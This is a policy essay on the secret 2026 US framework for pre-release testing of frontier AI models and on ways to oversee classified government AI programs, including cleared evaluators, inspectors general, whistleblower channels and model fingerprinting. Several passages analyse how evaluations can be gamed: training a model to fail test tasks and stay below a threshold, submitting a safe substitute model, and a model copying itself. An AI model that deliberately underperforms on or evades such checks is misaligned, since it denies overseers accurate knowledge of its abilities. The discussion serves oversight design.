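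The framework exempts open models, which anyone can download. This is odd, because testing before release matters more for open models. A company can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did with Fable, but cannot recall copies of an open one. The exemption may exist partly because many of the strongest open models are Chinese. A lobbyist told Axios that the framework was never the right tool for those models, because it depends on companies that want to cooperate with Washington (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). In August, officials told companies that they were considering adding open models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026).

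The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had become the government's main AI testing unit and published some of its findings, including security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Days after the order, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews while they put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo summarized.

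The framework was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. On 6 December, VandeHei wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He did not name the models or explain the legal basis. Some may be the models restricted in June, so it is unclear how many cases remain secret.

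### What each party can know

Congress has learned little more than the public, and the order does not require any report to Congress. On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again. His letter refers to "reports" that CAISI had been told to stop, so he apparently knew of the policy from the news (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Several other senators wrote to ask for details of the framework. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unanswered which models the framework covers and who may read it.

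The intelligence committees may know more, because the NSA has a general duty to keep them informed of its intelligence activities. But the NSA could argue that testing a commercial product is not an intelligence activity. Even if it did brief the committees, their members could not share classified details with colleagues writing AI laws.

| Party | What it can learn | What it may be unable to learn |
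|---|---|---|
| Developer at the White House meetings | The procedure, from memory, and any results that officials share | The test questions and perhaps the exact threshold |
| That developer's uncleared staff | The company's own test results | Whether the model they are training will be covered |
| Developer not invited | The order and press reports | The procedure |
| Legislator | The same, plus officials' answers to letters and perhaps a classified briefing | How often officials restrict models, and why |
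| Outside researcher | How the released model behaves | What the government found, and what the company changed as a result |
| Foreign government | What researchers can learn, plus anything its spies find or Washington shares | What the NSA did with its early access |

Uncleared staff matter because they make most of the decisions that determine what a model can do. Two cleared executives who knew the threshold could tell engineers to make the model worse at finding software flaws, but could not explain how much worse or which kind of flaw the government cares about. Even people with access to the framework may not have a usable definition of a frontier model. One source told Axios that the government's approach was to tell companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model, "you know what I mean".

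An outside researcher can test a model after its release, but the released version may differ from the one the government saw. If a released model refuses to write attack code, the researcher can't tell whether the company always planned that safeguard or added it because of a secret finding. A late release is also poor evidence of government pressure, since companies often delay models for their own reasons.

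Foreign governments have a further concern, because the NSA hacks foreign networks as well as defending American ones. Tim Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, said in August that it was discussing access with leading developers to carry out the order. He did not name the companies or confirm that any had given the NSA an unreleased model (Bennet, 2026, *Tim Kosiba*). During a 30-day review, the agency could find flaws in software that foreign banks and ministries use. The order attaches conditions on "use" to this access, which might prevent the agency from exploiting those flaws, but the conditions are secret. The order also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs to vulnerable software, but it does not explicitly require the NSA to report every flaw it finds.

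Allies don't know whether they qualify as trusted partners. When Axios asked, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

### Secret tests and secret thresholds

A threshold is a rule, and a test is a way to find out whether a model meets it. For example, the threshold might be that a model can take over a defended company network, without human help, in at least half of its attempts. The test would be a set of specific networks with specific flaws. Developers would know what to measure if the threshold were published, but publishing the test would reveal the flaws that a model is supposed to find for itself.

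| What the government could publish | Status in December 2026 | Main risk of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Classified | Developers can train models on them |
| A model's results | Shared "as appropriate" | Attackers learn what the model can break into |
| Threshold | Classified, according to press reports | Developers can aim just below it |
| Procedure | Unclassified but withheld | None that officials have explained |

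The case for keeping the questions secret is strong. Developers want high scores on most tests, but here they may want a low one to avoid a review. Suppose the government uses 100 break-in tasks and covers any model that completes at least 50. A model that can complete 60 would be covered, but a developer that knew the tasks could train it to fail 15 of those 60, lowering its score to 45. The model would still be almost as good as before at breaking into anything else.

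The government can also argue that publishing results too early is dangerous. The government and the AI companies began discussing the companies' codebreaking progress in the summer but kept quiet about it for months. In December the NSA publicly urged organizations to upgrade their encryption and issued guidelines on how to do it. OpenAI and Anthropic then announced that they had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, though not in the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. An announcement in the summer might have led attackers, including Chinese intelligence, to look for the same weaknesses before defenders had any guidelines.

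The encryption episode also shows that the government can publish a warning without the dangerous details. The companies disclosed that the weaknesses existed and which standards were safe, but not how to exploit the weaknesses. A report on an AI model could similarly state that the model exceeded the threshold but omit the names of the software it had broken into.

Another argument is that the NSA is, as VandeHei writes, the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models for dangerous abilities. That is a good reason to involve the NSA, but CAISI also tested frontier models before their release and published some of its results. One can therefore support secret tests without wanting the whole process inside an intelligence agency. Representative Lori Trahan, quoted in Nolan (2026), argues that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

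The argument for a secret threshold is weaker but has some merit. Publishing the threshold would show foreign governments which abilities worry American officials, and perhaps which attacks American networks cannot withstand. It would also let a developer keep a model's abilities just below the threshold. But a model that really is worse at hacking is less dangerous, so the policy would have partly succeeded. The danger is a model that only appears worse, which secret test questions could help reveal.

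Some people welcome the tests themselves. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that any workable mandatory system would need a government benchmark that can detect a dangerous level of ability. Congress could later attach public rules to that benchmark.

### No appeal and room for favoritism

Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that the government should review models with advanced hacking abilities and keep some technical details secret. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), she objects to the government's discretion over the review, arguing that a developer should be able to predict, before it finishes training a model, whether the government will want to review it. Training can take months and be very expensive, and a developer that learns the answer only at the end has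 already spent that time and money.

She also wants companies to be free to release a model if the review passes 30 days without a decision, unless the government names a legal power to stop the release and explains why. The Brennan Center notes that under the present order, a company can in theory ignore the government's concerns and release the model. But the company would risk the treatment that Anthropic received, and nobody outside the government knows how serious a disagreement would have to be to provoke that.

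A company also has no clear way to challenge a decision. De Mooy proposes a written explanation, with only narrow deletions for national security, and an appeal to a different authority. This would help even if the NSA were usually right. Suppose it reviews 20 models a year and wrongly restricts 5% of them, or one model a year. Without an explanation, the company that developed that model might not know which of its own measurements to check.

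The choice of trusted partners leaves the most room for favoritism. De Mooy puts the number of approved organizations at roughly 100, but the government has not published how it chose them. Early access is valuable because a bank that gets a model a month before its competitors can find and fix flaws in its own systems first. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration giving early access to the Republican National Committee but not its Democratic counterpart before an election. The critics do not cite an actual case of the government choosing partners this way.

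Outsiders could not recognize such a case. A list of 100 organizations chosen for their importance to national infrastructure might look much like a list that included a few political friends. The Anthropic shutdown is also ambiguous, because officials described a security problem while the company was fighting the Pentagon in court. Either the security concern or the legal dispute could have led to the same letter, so the letter is weak evidence for both motives. Published criteria would let outsiders check whether the government had applied them equally.

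Critics on the right make many of the same complaints. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in Semafor. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the White House has put the tests in a "black box". Semafor also reports a concern that companies that officials have not briefed may stay out because they know too little about the framework. Secrecy could then reduce the number of models the government can test.

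### The export-control compromise

De Mooy proposes instead that the government publish the thresholds and classify the tests. She points out that American export rules worked this way for decades. The government published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds at which exports needed a license, but kept secret its methods for assessing these technologies.

The encryption export rules of the 1990s show both the benefit and the danger of a clear numerical limit. American companies could generally export mass-market software with 40-bit keys but faced much stricter controls on stronger encryption. Key length was easy to check, so a company knew which rules would apply before it wrote the product. But many companies sold weak encryption to stay within the rules, and some of it survived long after the government relaxed them. In 2015, Adrian and colleagues broke 512-bit primes left over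 from those limits.

Companies can design precisely around a published number, as Nvidia did with export controls on AI chips. In 2022 the US government restricted exports of these chips to China based partly on how fast they could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia slowed that connection on its A100 chip and sold the result in China as the A800, until the government tightened the rule the following year. The government had to keep revising the public threshold, but it still had some value because it let Nvidia plan and let everyone else see how Nvidia had adapted.

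AI models are harder to fit into this scheme because a specification sheet can't show how well a model hacks. A developer has to test for that, and its tests will not exactly match the government's secret ones. Suppose the public threshold is a 50% success rate, and the developer's results are usually within 10 percentage points of the government's. The developer would then need to ask only about models that score between 40% and 60%, because a model that scores 20% is almost certainly not covered and one that scores 80% almost certainly is. With a secret threshold, it might have to ask about every model. The compromise therefore gives developers less certainty than a count of bits did, but much more than they have now.

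The government could also publish a limit on training compute, which developers know in advance. De Mooy notes that several American proposals have used 10²⁶ FLOP and that the European Union uses 10²⁵. But if training methods keep improving at their past rate, a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model two years later with one-eighth of the compute and escape review. Further training can also make a finished model much better at hacking with little extra compute. De Mooy therefore treats compute as a way to choose which models to examine, not as a measure of danger.

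Published thresholds would not have prevented the June shutdown. Commerce acted under the export rules that De Mooy cites as a model of openness, and those rules let it impose a new requirement on a single company by private letter. A public threshold for AI would give developers the predictability they want only if officials also had to explain publicly any restriction on a model below it.

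## Ways to check a classified AI program without full access

The 2026 testing framework covers models that companies plan to release, so outsiders can try those models later. If an agency trains or adapts a model for secret use, the public may never get to try it, so people with some access have to check it on the public's behalf.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a legal scholar, calls this problem the "double black box". Classification hides a decision from the public and most officials. Part of the decision is also hidden from people inside the program, because users and even programmers generally cannot see how an AI system reached its recommendation, as she explains in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*. An overseer with access to an ordinary secret program can ask officials why they chose a target, but officials who relied on an AI system may not fully know.

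Since the public cannot scrutinize these programs directly, Deeks would rely on substitutes. The traditional ones are Congress, the courts, government lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers. She wants Congress to regulate high-risk national security AI with a law modeled on the covert action statute. She would also rely on foreign allies, state and local governments, and technology companies, which can bargain with the government because they have information or equipment it needs.

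*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book, finds several weak points. The covert action rules assume a distinct operation that the president can report, but an AI system that supports battlefield commanders may run continuously. Congress would have to decide which of the system's thousands of outputs deserve a notice. Patel adds that members may have little interest in restraining these systems, because both parties consider AI essential to competing with China. Patel is most skeptical about the companies, which want to sell AI to the government and often warn against regulation.

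Events since then partly support her. Anthropic tried to limit what the Pentagon could do with Claude, but the Pentagon turned to eight other suppliers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) then required defense and intelligence agencies to make sure no company can disable an AI system their personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. An army has good reason to want that in a war, but the requirement leaves a company with little leverage after it delivers a model.

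Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to oversight than the difficulty of explaining how a model reaches its outputs. A tester can measure how often a model mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones without knowing why it makes that mistake. An explanation would help most in predicting what the model will do in untested situations.

### Rules for secret government AI

President Joe Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security led to a detailed framework for agencies. The text, listed as *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, banned some uses, such as removing people from decisions critical to launching nuclear weapons. It classed others, such as labeling someone a terrorist, as "high-impact". Before a high-impact use, an agency had to test the system in a realistic setting and, where practicable, have it evaluated by someone not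 directly involved in developing it, who could be an official at the same agency. The agency's chief AI officer could waive these safeguards for up to a year at a time.

President Trump rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026, three days after he ordered the secret tests of commercial models. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) argues that Biden's memorandum had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and made them dependent on single suppliers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* objects that the replacement gives agencies little information on how to protect people's rights.

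The new memorandum still requires agencies to test their AI and keep it controllable. It leaves the details to a governance policy and a classified annex, both due by 3 September. As of early December, the policy does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell which of the old safeguards still apply.

A president cannot rescind an act of Congress. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, has several provisions on military and intelligence AI. Section 1533, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), orders the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing AI models and apply it to all its "major" AI systems. But a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and the definition excludes systems still in research or testing.

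Section 1533 would not require the Pentagon to assess a model used by only 40 NSA specialists to break into foreign networks, however dangerous the model was. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) warn in *The NDAA* that some of the most powerful systems might be available to only a few users. They also question the schedule, because companies release new frontier models many times a year but the Pentagon has until 2028 to finish its first assessments.

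| Rule | Main requirement | Who receives the results | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 memorandum and framework | Test high-impact uses and list them every year | White House, with a public count of waivers | Rescinded |
| June 2026 memorandum | Write a new governance policy and standard test methods | White House, with some publication possible | In force, but no policy visible |
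| Section 1533 | Assess the Pentagon's major AI systems | Defense committees, in briefings | In force, with assessments due by January 2028 |
| Section 1535 | Have senior officials plan for advanced AI | Congress, in a report | In force, with the report due by 31 January 2027 |
| Section 1061 | Report waivers of the policy on autonomous weapons within 30 days | Defense committees, in an unclassified notice | In force |
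| Sections 6602 and 6603 | Track and test intelligence agencies' AI | Mainly the agencies | In force |
| Senate bill of October 2026 | Make large AI contractors report security problems and worrying model behavior | Pentagon | Proposed |

Outsiders cannot always tell whether officials are following a rule. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the Pentagon had set up the committee that section 1535 required by 1 April. The department did not have to announce the committee, so this is only weak evidence of delay.

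According to Lawfare, section 6602 requires tracking how effective, safe and lawful intelligence agencies' AI systems are. Section 6603 covers commercial models on classified networks. Its provisions include secure places to evaluate models and testing standards that take account of risk, according to the summary in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*.

The Senate bill comes from Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that it would apply to companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million. They would have to disclose who can access their models' weights and any past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. They would also have to report serious security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours, and worrying model behavior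 within seven days of discovering that it was material.

The bill would do more to help the Pentagon oversee its suppliers than to help anyone oversee the Pentagon. A company may not see how its model behaves after an agency retrains it on secret data. The seven-day limit would also give companies a reason to put off deciding that a problem is material.

### Cleared evaluators

The most direct check is to give independent experts security clearances and let them test the model on the program's own computers. They would see the model, its instructions and the results, and then send a classified report to a congressional committee or an oversight board.

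Patel supports a board modeled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body within the executive branch that can see classified information. The existing board has reviewed airport security officers' use of facial recognition, but she thinks it would need a much larger mission and budget to cover national security AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests placing full-time auditors inside AI developers. This idea is well tested in the nuclear power industry, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American plant since 1978.

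*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a stronger version for a scenario in which the US government takes over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of thinking. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to stop the project from training a new model or giving one wider permissions. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each checkpoint, so that the people managing the risks would not be evaluating their own work.

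Hastings-Woodhouse would also require a new report whenever a model shows a dangerous ability on a set list or its "effective compute" rises by a set amount. Effective compute is the computing used in training, adjusted for better methods. These triggers would fill a gap in the laws on secret programs, which may let an agency replace a model with a much stronger one without telling Congress.

OpenAI's safety framework reportedly called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A secret program could be required to report at the same thresholds. If it kept pace with past industry trends, its effective compute would grow about 14-fold a year, so it would report about every three months under the doubling rule and about every eight months under the sixfold rule.

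Few cleared evaluators may be available or independent, because few people can both test a frontier model and pass a background check, and those who can may want future contracts from the program they evaluate. The NSA already has testers and secret benchmarks, but it also uses AI to hack foreign networks, so it would be judging its own tools. The June memorandum calls for a reserve of AI experts from outside government and a test range for national security AI. Both could help independent evaluators, but the White House describes the reserve as support for federal work, not as a check on it.

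### What a pass or fail would reveal

Suppose a cleared team may test a secret model for two weeks but publish only "pass" or "fail". The test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones.

If a reader thinks that 20 in 100 such models are dangerous, a published result of just "pass" or "fail" would change that estimate a lot. Of the 20 dangerous models, 16 fail and 4 pass. Of the 80 safe ones, 8 fail and 72 pass. A model that passes therefore has a 4 in 76 chance of being dangerous, or about 5%, while a model that fails has a 16 in 24 chance, or about 67%.

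This assumes the team tested the model the agency uses. An agency with a dangerous model could submit a safe one instead, which would pass 90% of the time. If half of the agencies with dangerous models did this, the share of them that passed would rise from 20% to 55%, and a pass would then leave a 13% chance that the model in use was dangerous. If all of them did it, a pass would be no evidence of whether the model in use was safe.

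An agency could also have five versions tested and publish only the best result. If all five are dangerous and the test has an independent 80% chance of catching each, there is a 67% chance that at least one will pass.

| What agencies with dangerous models do | Risk after a pass, starting from 5% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit the model they use | 1% | 5% | 18% |
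| Submit a safe substitute half the time | 3% | 13% | 38% |
| Submit five versions and publish the best result | 4% | 16% | 43% |
| Always submit a safe substitute | 5% | 20% | 50% |

The team could prevent much of this by choosing which version to test from the program's records, without advance notice. It could also publish the test date, how many versions it tested and who chose them. These facts would reveal little about what the model does but would let readers tell which row of the table applies. The date matters because a pass in March is poor evidence about a model that the agency retrained in June.

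The 80% figure is hard to establish because the team would have to try its test on models it already knew to be dangerous, and it might have only a few. If the test were also secret, the public would have to take the figure on trust.

### Technical staff and inspectors general

Congress can use a classified report only if someone there understands it. An older article in Just Security recommends organizing the intelligence committees' staff by subject instead of by agency, as some committees already do, so that one person could follow AI across all the agencies. It also recommends reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until 1995, and holding closed briefings on important AI projects every six months. The staff would advise members using whatever documents the committee could obtain. A technical adviser might have helped Senator Rockefeller judge the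 NSA's surveillance program in 2003, but only if the White House had let the adviser into the briefing.

The article also sensibly urges Congress to stop judging AI projects by fixed costs and schedules, because developers change their plans as they learn. Its advice that committees act like a company's board and leave most details to the agencies is riskier. Senate staff read the CIA's internal records, which contain the kind of detail a board leaves to management, and found that the agency had misdescribed its interrogation program.

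Inspectors general could check a classified AI program more thoroughly if they had clear authority to run their own tests. Their staff would need a copy of the model, secure computers and the agency's test records. The inspector general would report the findings to the agency's head and the congressional committees. Because an inspector general already works inside the agency, these tests would reveal the secret to fewer new people than tests by an outside team.

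An inspector general also needs a standard to judge programs against. The 2024 framework provided one by requiring realistic tests before any high-impact use. Until agencies adopt detailed new rules, an inspector may have trouble showing that a badly tested system violates any requirement. At the Pentagon, the assessment framework that section 1533 requires by June 2027 could provide a new standard.

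Internal overseers depend on funding and staff from the government they check. Patel wrote in July 2025 that the administration was making sweeping cuts to oversight personnel. She wants Congress to set minimum staffing levels and require some of these officials to report directly to its committees. She also points out that chief AI officers have to both promote AI and make sure it is safe, which gives them a reason to approve weak systems.

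### Summaries and statistics

The public could learn, without seeing anything secret, more than whether a program passed or failed. The 2024 framework required an annual unclassified count of the waivers each department had granted. It also required an inventory of high-impact uses, but agencies sent that only to the president's national security adviser.

A count of waivers is hard to interpret without the number of high-impact uses at the agency. Twelve waivers would be alarming at an agency with 15 such uses and routine at one with 1,500. An agency could also publish how many systems it has, how many it tested, and how many it withdrew after a test. These totals would reveal little about any one system at a large agency, but at a small one they might reveal that a particular program exists.

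Agencies can probably publish more than they usually say they can. Patel notes that Congress ordered the government to review the secret surveillance court's important opinions for possible release. The public learned from the redacted opinions how some surveillance programs worked and whether agencies had obeyed the court. She suggests similar reviews for AI inventories, though she is not optimistic that agencies would volunteer much detail.

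Congress can require a useful unclassified summary, as it does in Section 1061. When the Pentagon waives its policy on autonomous weapons, it must send the defense committees an unclassified notice with its reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected length of the waiver. The Pentagon can put sensitive details in a classified annex. Officials could still make the unclassified part too vague to be useful, but a committee that also has the annex would notice.

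### Protected reporting by insiders

Engineers who work on a secret model will usually know about a problem before any overseer does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers whistleblower programs one of the few methods governments could introduce right away, because such programs need no new technology. Vladimir Pasechnik, an insider in the Soviet biological weapons program, revealed that it was far larger than Western agencies had thought.

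An insider's report gives the overseer an allegation to investigate, not a test result. The chance of getting one depends heavily on how many people can recognize a violation. If 200 engineers can, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will do so is 87%. But rules that divide up the work to limit what spies can learn also keep honest employees from noticing that something is wrong. If only ten engineers can recognize the violation, the chance of a report falls to 10%.

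Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel through which engineers can raise complaints that the project must resolve, not just record. A representative would argue the case so that the engineer could stay anonymous. The proposal would also protect employees who reasonably believe that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, because the existing standard of a "substantial and specific danger" may be too hard to meet for a risk nobody has seen before. The 2024 framework required agencies to maintain ways for staff to report unsafe uses internally, but that requirement ended when the framework did.

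For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that sends critical intelligence to the president and other top officials. CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. A fast channel would help if a model started copying itself to other computers, but it would not help with a danger that the project's leaders already knew about and had accepted.

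Financial rewards might encourage more whistleblowers to come forward. Scher cites the Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Reports about a secret government program would seldom lead to a fine that could be shared, so Congress would have to fund rewards another way. It would also have to discourage false reports, since few outsiders could check them.

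### Proving compliance without revealing the model

Technical methods could in principle show that a program follows a rule while keeping its model secret. For example, the program could calculate a digital fingerprint of its model, a short number that changes if anyone alters the weights, and cleared evaluators would test that model. Later, a secure device on the program's computers would compare the running model's fingerprint with the approved one and send out only "match" or "no match".

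Checking on random days whether the program is using the model the evaluators tested would make it risky to swap models. If the program used an unapproved model on 20% of days and could not switch back before a check, ten checks would have an 89% chance of catching it. A match would confirm only the model's identity, not that the evaluators' test was adequate.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes three technical approaches for rival states that do not trust each other. Security features built into AI chips could record what the chips do. Devices on the cables between chips could intercept their traffic and check it against what the operator declared. Sensors could measure power use to see whether the declared work accounts for all the computing. As part of the same approach, a separate trusted cluster could repeat parts of that work to confirm the results.

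None of these approaches is ready to catch a determined government. The paper concludes that a state could probably get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. Some chips already have suitable security features, but an inspector would have to trust the manufacturer. The technical checks also apply only to projects that use thousands of chips for months, so they would miss an agency that adapts a commercial model on one or two servers.

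Scher cites research showing that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the new methods in two leading models. Monitoring large clusters would miss much of that work, but software might help with checking smaller projects. Scher suggests that an AI system could review a developer's code and experiment logs and report only apparent violations, so that inspectors would not see the developer's methods. But the developer might trick the system or give it the wrong code.

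Within one country, evaluators with security clearances can do most of what these devices would do, and Congress could require agencies to admit these evaluators now. Rival states need the devices more, because neither would let the other's inspectors examine its best model.

### Security costs and oversight gains

Every evaluator is another person who could leak the secret or be recruited by a spy. If each of ten evaluators has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, together they add at most about one percentage point to the risk of a leak. If agencies withdraw every model that fails, the test described earlier stops 16 dangerous models in every 100 models it examines. A leak would have to do about 16 times as much harm as a dangerous model before the leaks alone outweighed the benefit. If half of the agencies with dangerous models submitted safe substitutes, the test would stop only eight, and a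 leak would have to do only about eight times as much harm.

On these numbers, false alarms are a bigger problem than leaks. The test also leads agencies to withdraw 8 safe models in every 100, some of which soldiers or analysts may need urgently. If agencies added an independent second test with the same error rates and withdrew only models that failed both, they would withdraw about one safe model instead of eight, but only 13 dangerous ones instead of 16. That trade would be worthwhile for a translation tool but not for a model that can attack power grids.

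Equipment brings different risks. A device that records traffic between chips holds information a foreign spy would want, and a weakness in it could let the spy into the whole cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that careless verification could expose secrets and concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs it.

Who should see the results also depends on whether the government admits the program exists. If it does, publishing a pass or fail does little harm. If it doesn't, even a "pass" would reveal the program, so the evaluators could report only to the congressional committees. The public would then have to trust committee members who may themselves depend on the evaluators' judgment.
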